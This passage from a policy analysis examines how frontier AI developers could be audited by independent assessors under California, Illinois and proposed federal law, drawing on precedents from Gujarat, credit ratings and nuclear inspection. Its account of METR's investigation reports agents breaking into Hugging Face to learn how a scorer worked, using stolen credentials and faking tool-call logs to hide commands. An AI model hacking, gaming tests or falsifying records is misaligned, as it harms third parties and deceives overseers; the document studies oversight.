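These criteria are very general, and much depends on the details the Agency adds. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the assessed companies will have a say in who qualifies to assess them. Some company influence is hard to avoid, since few people outside the companies know how their systems work. Including engineers from rival firms may help a little, because the others would object to a rule that suited only one firm.

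Under SB 813, assessors choose whether to seek designation as an IVO, and the bill states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California. A developer might still hire one to satisfy an investor or insurer, or because a court could take the audit into account. But an organization deciding whether to spend a year preparing an application cannot tell how many clients the designation would bring.

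### The governor's earlier deadlines

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the Agency to carry them out faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brings forward two of the three main dates, citing AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
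| Agency sets up the register of AI auditors (AB 1405) | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors begins (AB 1405) | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors will thus be able to register for 13 months before registration becomes mandatory. For IVOs, the statute sets a deadline only for the criteria, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state had to certify IVOs by January 2028. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date by which the Agency must designate the first IVO.

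The order also called for advice on whether to go further, such as by requiring every large frontier developer to have IVOs working on its premises. The Agency consulted four outside experts and issued its report on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. This mandate would guarantee demand for IVOs, which SB 813 does not do. It would need new legislation, which California's legislators could introduce from December 7 and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign.

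### Applying for a federal license

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set a much higher bar for entry than California does. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations for licensing IVOs. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, each applicant would submit a plan that contains:

1. the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use in judging whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate;
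2. its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer carries it out;
3. its method for keeping its tests up to date as models and companies change;
4. any subcontractors it intends to use;
5. the technical qualifications of its own staff and of those subcontractors.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the Under Secretary. Once licensed, an IVO would have to report its funding sources and audit its own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. It could lose the license if, for example, its plan proved misleading.

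The Under Secretary could not make the finding about the plan if the wording were applied literally. An IVO can recommend corrective action but cannot compel it, so its plan cannot "ensure" that a developer's model is acceptably safe. Small risks are also hard to measure. In practice the Under Secretary would presumably license applicants whose methods were as good as current knowledge allows. It would be better for the bill to state that standard, because an official who wanted to block an applicant could cite the literal wording, and a rejected applicant could object that successful applicants had not met it either.

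The independence finding has a similar difficulty, because if developers pay for their assessments, a licensed IVO will earn most of its money from the industry it is supposed to be independent of. SB 813 expressly allows the assessed party to pay at reasonable market rates. The federal bill leaves the point to regulation, so the Under Secretary would have to decide whether independence rules out only shareholdings and personal ties or also limits how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer. A limit of 20% per client would require at least five clients, which might be nearly the whole market.

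### Selection, payment and forbidden interests

A license determines who may audit developers, but not which licensed auditor examines a particular developer or who pays. Legislators often treat selection and payment as a single question of independence, although they can be decided separately. A state could pay for the audit from a public fund while letting the developer choose the auditor, or it could assign the auditor and bill the developer.

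| Role | Who selects | Who pays | Forbidden interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered auditor, California (AB 1405) | The client | The client, "reasonable compensation" | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit |
| IVO, California (SB 813) | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, at market rates | Pay that depends on the result; dependence on the developer |
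| Auditor, Illinois (SB 315) | The developer | The developer | The auditor must be an independent third party |
| Compliance auditor, FRONTIER Act, section 4 | The developer | The developer | A financial interest of either in the other; pay that depends on the result |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act, section 5 | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | Not specified, presumably the developer | Left to regulation, apart from independence from the AI industry |

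In every row, the developer selects the auditor and either pays it or probably will. The rows differ in the last column. SB 813 and section 4 of the federal bill expressly forbid a fee that depends on the auditor's findings. AB 1405 has no express ban, though such a fee would almost certainly count as an interest likely to impair independence. Section 5 of the federal bill has no such ban for IVOs, even though their judgments leave more room for bias than a compliance audit does. The regulations on conflicts of interest could add one.

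A ban on success fees is worth having, but it deals only with the crudest form of the problem. An auditor that wants another contract next year has a financial interest in the result even if this year's fee doesn't depend on it. Suppose each client pays an IVO $10 million a year and would normally stay for another five years. If a harsh report raises the client's chance of leaving from 5% to 25%, it costs the IVO 0.20 × $50 million, or $10 million, in expected income, which equals a full year's fee from that client.

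Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This pressure comes from the need for access as well as money. An evaluator that refused all fees would still need the developer to let it in again, so paying auditors from public funds would not be enough if developers continued to choose them.

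According to CalMatters, California's November report recommends that the state license IVOs and consider having officials assign evaluations to them, instead of letting AI companies hire their own. One of the four experts consulted was Gillian Hadfield, whose theory of regulatory markets has companies choose among competing private regulators. Assignment would remove that choice, so assessors could no longer win business by pleasing a developer, though they might still compete for a place on the state's list.

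Having officials assign assessors also has risks. A hostile administration could send its harshest assessor to a company it disliked, and an official who knows little about the field could send a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a biological risk. Choosing among qualified assessors at random would solve the first problem. If the state kept a separate list for each kind of risk, random choice would also solve most of the second. Environmental regulators in India have tried random assignment, with unusually careful measurement of the results.

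### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, then sent the auditor's report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the Board on a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories subject to audit to new rules, while the rest continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

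The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated its measurements at the same spot.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

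Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a chimney. When the researchers repeated the measurements at factories under those rules, they found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many had made up a suitable number and some may not have measured anything.

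Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, when a factory could not hire or drop them and someone might check their numbers. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

By the end of the experiment, factories under the new rules had also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters. These factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the Board concentrated its penalties, which could include closure, on extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

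### What would carry over to frontier AI

The main lesson from Gujarat applies well to AI audits. When the audited company chooses and pays its auditors, they can be wrong on a huge scale while every report looks in order, and changing the terms of their work can correct this without replacing them. A compliance auditor deciding whether a developer ran its tests on time faces the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat deciding whether to write down the real reading.

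However, the experiment introduced its changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment, or only random assignment, might get much less than an 80% reduction in false reports. The repeated measurements may have been the most important part, because they gave auditors a reason to be accurate as well as removing a reason to lie. But repeating a measurement requires a fact that two people can measure separately. A second team can repeat a test on an AI model or look at the same logs, but if two assessors disagree on whether a safeguard is adequate, they have no instrument to settle it. Paying for accuracy would be harder still, because an IVO whose bonus depended on agreeing with a second IVO would learn to guess the second one's answer.

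The small number of companies is the other obstacle. With hundreds of factories, random assignment made it unlikely that an auditor would soon meet the same client again. Suppose there are three IVOs and the state draws lots for each developer every year. The chance that a developer gets this year's IVO again at least once in the following three years is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%, so both sides would have reasons to stay on good terms. Central payment also wouldn't prevent the developer from rewarding a lenient assessor in other ways, such as hiring the assessor's staff, which AB 1405 allows as soon as the audit ends.

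An annual lottery would also waste effort, because an IVO may need months to understand a developer's systems, and each change would give another group of outsiders access to secrets worth stealing. A longer fixed term, perhaps three years, that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would be more practical. The IVO would have time to learn the systems and could not win an extension by being lenient. The state could draw the next IVO by lot from those that had not just served.

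Even truthful audit reports will have little effect unless someone acts on them. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator already punished the worst offenders. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act sets no such penalty for inadequate safeguards, so choosing and paying IVOs better would give the government more reliable information but give the developer little reason to respond.

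### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the state recognizes private assessors but lets those being assessed choose and pay them. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s, they sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

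*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings during and after the gap between those dates. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is an unusually clean test of the effect of payment because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

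The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave credit rating agencies an official role in 1975, when it began to recognize some of them and let brokers use their ratings to calculate how much capital the brokers needed. Recognition brought the agencies more business but did not make them more careful. In the 2000s a small number of banks packaged mortgages into securities and could take each package to whichever agency seemed likely to rate it most favorably. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, reported in 2011 that Moody's had put its top rating on 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that got the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded.

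Conflicts of interest explain only part of this. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. But the case still weakens the argument that reputation would keep IVOs honest. Moody's and S&P had built their reputations over most of a century, and bond defaults are common enough for outsiders to check an agency's record. IVOs would start without an established reputation, and outsiders would see too few failures to check their records in the same way.

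More competition among rating agencies didn't help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on barriers to a "competitive and robust" market for IVOs and on threats to their independence. If developers choose their IVOs, lowering those barriers could worsen the threats to independence.

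Congress considered assignment for rating agencies too. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned an agency to rate each new mortgage security or similar product. The final law reduced this to a study, and the SEC never set up the system. Governments will find it easier to assign assessors before an industry has grown up around developers choosing their own. Frontier AI has no such industry yet, but OpenAI said in October that it was finalizing agreements with outside safety assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

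### How many bodies could do the work

Few organizations could perform an adequacy assessment today. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have mainly tested what models can do and reported when a model behaves badly. An IVO would also have to continuously examine a company's governance, security and monitoring, and defend its conclusions before a federal official. Large accounting firms have the staff and are used to writing reports that stand up in court, but they would need to hire or borrow people with the technical knowledge.

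The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to a specialist, so long as the IVO stayed fully responsible for the result and the subcontractor met the same rules on conflicts, qualifications and confidentiality. An accounting firm could then hold the license while a group such as Apollo Research ran the tests. This is probably the quickest way to get several IVOs started, but three competing IVOs might all hire the same specialists. Choosing between the IVOs, by lottery or otherwise, would then matter much less, and a mistake in one specialist group's methods could appear in every developer's report.

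The bill also ties the developers' duty to the supply of IVOs. A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to accept a client. The duty never begins if no IVO qualifies. But if a single small IVO does, the one-year period starts for every company already above the threshold, though the IVO may have room for only one of them. A better trigger would be a finding that the licensed IVOs together can serve all the companies covered. If they could not do so by a final date, the government would do the work itself.

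The licensing official would also need experts to judge whether an applicant's biological tests are sound. The obvious place to find them is CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In that condition, it would find it hard to tell whether a well-written application was also a good one.

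Money is the most immediate constraint on the assessors. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in his interview with CNBC. The work is expensive even before salaries. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, The Next Web reported. Fees from developers could eventually cover such costs, but no California or federal law yet guarantees an IVO any clients, and an organization has to hire staff before it can show a licensing official that it is ready to do the work.

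In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture proposed a plan to fund outside assessors. Such funding could let assessors recruit staff, buy computing time and develop tests before licensing begins, without waiting for a legislature. It could also let more organizations apply for the first licenses, so the Under Secretary would not have to either license a sole applicant or license no one. It would do less to ease the shortage of specialists.

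Anthropic would be funding its own assessors, and a grant can make them more dependent than a fee would. A fee pays for a defined piece of work, whereas an assessor that has hired its whole staff with a grant may have to dismiss people if the donor loses interest. Anthropic's rivals could also fairly object that the same assessors might examine them with a competitor's money. Accenture's involvement does not make the arrangement much more neutral, since it has a business partnership with Anthropic and sells services built on Anthropic's models.

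The plan's funding could also legally disqualify the organizations it was meant to prepare, if either the federal or the California authority took a strict view of it. Under the federal bill, an applicant that relied on the plan would have to disclose the money and still demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. California lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but a grant for general support is not payment for an assessment, so the Agency will have to specify in its criteria how to treat such grants.

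A donor can reduce the problem by giving several years' money in advance to a fund it doesn't control and letting the fund decide who gets it. Contributions from several developers would make the fund less dependent on any one of them, though not on the industry as a whole. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a developer could not stop paying after a bad report. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act already includes a small levy, a fee the Under Secretary would charge large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend it to pay for IVOs. California's report proposes a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors, but the proceeds would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, that surcharge would make developers a little less likely to buy an audit.

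## Access, assessment and reporting in the routine cycle

An assessment starts with a request for access and should end when someone confirms that the developer has fixed the faults. The steps in between are tests and interviews, draft findings, a report and corrective action. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so it can slow or narrow most of these steps without openly refusing anything.

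### From a request for access to a corrected fault

Suppose an IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act wants to check a developer's biological weapons filter. It asks for the filter's test logs, the dangerous requests used in those tests, interviews with the engineers, and a working copy of the model with the filter attached. Under the U.S. House text, the developer must give timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably needs them. Section 5 sets no specific deadline and provides no quick way to resolve disputes over what the assessment needs. A developer could therefore delay the assessment for weeks by disputing whether the IVO needs to see the engineers' internal messages.

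The developer may also impose security rules, but section 5 requires them to be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The collection of dangerous requests would be useful to an attacker, so the developer could reasonably insist that the IVO read it in a closed room. A ban on taking notes would be harder to defend, because the IVO would later have little to support its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

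Next, the IVO tries to get dangerous requests past the filter. The developer can limit this testing by capping the number of requests or making only certain engineers available. It could even supply a model slightly different from the one its customers use, and the IVO could rule this out only with access to the live system. If the IVO has no biologists, it may also limit the testing by just rerunning the developer's tests and getting the same results. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria.

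Suppose the IVO's testers get a fifth of their requests past the filter. A careful auditor would let the developer check the facts before reporting this, since the testers may have mistakenly used an account with special permissions. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. The bill does not provide for this. It requires the IVO to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which keeps the developer from delaying the report, but an IVO could still privately show the developer a draft first. Regulations could allow five working days for factual corrections and require the IVO to keep every draft.

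The final report must identify the weakness and recommend a correction. The IVO's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings, including the IVO's opinion.

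The bill sets no deadline for fixing the filter. A developer could announce on day 14 that it intends to retrain the filter, get a favorable opinion, and still be retraining it when the next report is due. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment in the meantime to check the repair, but it would be simpler to give each corrective action its own deadline and have the IVO repeat its test then. Without either check, the only evidence of the repair may be the developer's description.

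### METR's six days at OpenAI

No IVO has yet done this work, but an investigation in the summer of 2026 gives a fairly good idea of the practical difficulties. OpenAI invited the nonprofit METR to examine how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the investigators' working conditions.

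Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The original plan was two days at the end of July. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. METR published its report on August 26, four weeks after the first visit began.

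OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators, who also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

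The investigators' view of the incident depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the earlier set. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have rested on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had selected.

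OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded a later episode in which agents compromised its own infrastructure. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs, which someone assessing adequacy would most want to examine. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

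According to The Decoder, a full inquiry into causes would require METR to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and had most of the relevant transcripts, but it could run only the less important of the two models, and how the behavior arose in training was out of scope.

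METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in credits, or nearly $70,000 for each day on site. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so three people could not have read them all. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. OpenAI therefore controlled both which evidence the investigators had and how fast they could work through it.

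METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which The Next Web pointed out came from the same model family as the attackers. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Its work was often unreliable. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific instance of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

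An IVO would be better off with its own computing budget and a second model from another company. To avoid sending one developer's secrets to a rival's servers, the IVO could run a model with publicly available weights on computers at the developer's premises.

The investigation also found that agents had deliberately faked tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The cases METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more successful tampering. If a company's own agents can alter its test logs, then even in an ordinary compliance audit the auditor has to check how the company protects those logs before relying on them.

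OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR did not see the report before publication and did not confirm its claims. Readers could easily mistake the collaboration for an endorsement, which is one reason an outside assessment should state clearly how much it covers.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At higher levels, auditors get access to more of the company and take less on trust. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, access could include the model's internal workings, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

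| Level | What the auditor needs | What the audit can establish | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Access to a particular system and substantial information from the company | Mainly the properties of that system, if the company's information is right | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
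| AAL-3 | Access across the company's relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Stronger conclusions about the full range of risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and verification to detect deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

For the biological weapons filter, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model and report what share of dangerous requests this version of the filter blocked. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the records of the release decision, question staff, and look for products or internal uses without the filter. An auditor at the top level could tell if the company had shown it false records and kept an unfiltered copy of the model running elsewhere.

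METR's investigation is hard to place on this scale. METR read more raw chains of thought than all but a very few outsiders have, but OpenAI ran the searches that produced the transcripts, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were unredacted. Assessors can therefore read a lot of confidential material and still be unable to rule out deception.

The scale would be most useful if every report had to state its level. Investors and the public could then tell a one-week test of a single model from a review of the whole company. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill expressly requires reports to state a level, although the Under Secretary could require it when setting minimum standards for assessments. A report should also name the steps the auditor could not take, since two AAL-1 audits may differ greatly.

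### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, including its duties to publish a framework and transparency reports and to follow the framework.

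In Illinois, the auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act uses similar language for its compliance audit but adds records, personnel and systems, and requires timely access. Because the Illinois text mentions only materials, a developer there could argue that it doesn't have to provide an interview or a session with a live model. Under both texts, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

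Within 30 days of receiving the Illinois auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and Emergency Management Agency. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

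DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer keeps the full text for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. The Act exempts any unredacted report in officials' possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to obtain a full copy occasionally. The Attorney General might get one through a lawsuit, but the reason for suing could be in the redacted part.

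Suppose an auditor found that a developer had released a model without running its biological weapons test. The auditor's report would have to describe this as a material deviation. The developer might then redact the name of the test on security grounds, leaving a sentence that says only that it departed from one pre-release procedure. An official reading that sentence could not tell whether the developer had skipped the test or a formality such as a signature.

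Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act copies much of the Illinois wording but largely avoids this problem. A developer that redacts a publication must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Another provision, however, gives the Under Secretary only a redacted version of the audit report on request. Congress should remove this apparent contradiction, because developers would have an incentive to rely on the narrower provision.

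Illinois could fix the problem with one sentence giving the Attorney General the full report, but the state would then have to store very sensitive documents securely. It could instead give its officials a right to read the report at the developer's offices, which would be less convenient but would create no extra copy for hackers to steal.

### The six-monthly federal report

Under section 5 of the federal bill, the assessor, an IVO, reports more directly to the government. The IVO decides how often to report based on the risks, within the six-month limit.

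| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Minimum frequency | Once a year | Every six months |
| First recipient of the full report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, simultaneously |
| Limits on the assessor's access | The report describes the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limitation |
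| Official access to the full text | No express right | The Under Secretary receives it; the US Attorney General may request it |
| Disputes over public redactions | No special procedure | The Under Secretary reviews them within 30 days of a request |
| New findings between reports | No special report | A supplemental report within seven days |

The duty to disclose limits on access may matter more than the shorter interval. A developer that refuses to let an IVO interview its security team would know that the Under Secretary will soon read about the refusal, and it could also be fined. Disclosure also protects the IVO, because nobody could later assume that it had examined something it never saw. But the IVO decides whether a limitation is material enough to disclose, and a lenient IVO could decide that a refused interview is not.

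Developers may reasonably worry about giving the government full reports, which could describe the weak points of a company's security in enough detail to help a foreign intelligence service. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a secure method for submitting reports and exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. These protections reduce the risk of disclosure but can't prevent a breach of the department's systems. An IVO could keep the most dangerous technical details in supporting files and bring them to Washington only when the Under Secretary asks for them.

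### Faults that appear between reports

An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, much better than it suits models. If a developer changes its model every month and its auditor reports once a year, the latest report will be on average about six months old and six versions behind. Reporting every six months would halve the delay. In the worst case under the Illinois rules, a fault that appears just after an audit could go unnoticed by auditors for a year, and the developer would then have another 30 days to publish.

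Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that it lapses automatically when those conditions change. A finding about a model's biological weapons filter might hold only for one version of the model without internet access. If the developer then gave the model a web browser, the finding would lapse, even if the next full assessment was five months away. They also propose combining periodic reviews of governance and safety culture with special reviews after a release or incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change at any time.

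The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to send a supplemental report between regular reports within seven days of determining that its earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, that its recommended corrections would no longer be adequate, or that the developer's previous response has become inaccurate or misleading. The report must state whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to assess that response. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The public might not hear about any of this, because the bill's publication duty covers only regular reports.

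If the IVO determines that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It may also refer any violation of section 5 to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in, but it could instead mention a lesser violation in its next report.

The seven-day period also begins only when the IVO makes its determination. Section 5 gives the IVO access on request but does not require the developer to tell the IVO that a model has changed. The IVO might learn of a change from a transparency report published on the day of release, but might not learn of a purely internal change for months. Developers should have to notify their IVO whenever they change a condition that a finding depends on.

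Even so, the Hugging Face attack moved too quickly for this procedure to stop. The agents set up their main message board on July 8, began the attack on July 11, and were winding down on July 12, when many of their runs ended. A routine assessor could have warned OpenAI beforehand that its agents could communicate through a shared software repository, but only the company's own monitoring could have caught the attack in time. An assessor should therefore test how quickly that monitoring raises an alarm and whether someone on duty can stop the agents.

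### Evaluators inside the company

An assessor who works inside the company all year is more likely to notice a change before the next report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would adopt the practice itself.

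Amodei called for evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions. Examining it during training differs substantially from testing a finished model, because evaluators could see a problem appear and ask how the company had dealt with it.

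Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) rightly treats this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. An embedded evaluator could compare the published account with what employees knew at the time.

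OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a matching pledge. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", with details to follow. His quick reply fits Amodei's view that one developer can push others to improve by setting an example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this can happen but considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. If so, matching them would not be enough.

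Neither pledge gives an evaluator any legal power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An embedded evaluator can notice warning signs, but a company bound only by a pledge can still release the model or end the arrangement.

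"Employee-like access" also needs a definition, because a junior engineer at a frontier developer may have no access to model weights or board papers while a senior security employee can see almost everything. The contract should list the systems, meetings and records open to the evaluator and require the company to log every refusal of access. Permanent access also creates a continuing security risk. Running tests on the company's own computers could reduce that risk, because the evaluator may then not need to hold copies of the weights.

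### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The closest precedent is the resident inspector at American nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based inspectors since the late 1970s. Federal rules require operators to give these inspectors office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

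This is almost the access that Amodei proposed, but the inspectors work for the government. The operator can't dismiss them or decide what they report. The Commission writes the inspection reports and publishes most of them, after the inspectors have explained their preliminary findings to the operator's managers. It can also shut the plant down, so the operator has more reason to take an unwelcome question seriously from an inspector than from someone it invited in.

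Inspectors who spend years at one plant learn what its normal operation looks like, but they may also grow close to the managers they see every day and begin to share their assumptions about which problems are serious. The Commission limits this risk by reassigning inspectors after at most seven years and by sending in specialists from outside the plant.

These measures can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the high-pressure water. The Commission had inspectors based at the plant while the damage developed. Its inspector general later found that officials had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare the owner the cost. Deference had thus affected decisions made well above the resident inspectors, and rotating them would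 not have removed it.

AI evaluators may be even more likely to become close to the companies they examine, because the field is small and many of them know the people they would be examining. A seven-year term would also be far too long, since a model can be obsolete within a year. A term of perhaps two years would give an evaluator time to learn the company's systems. A separate team that had never worked there could occasionally review the evaluator's files. The contract could also require a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job with the company, a requirement California dropped from AB 1405.

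### Who controls what the evaluator publishes

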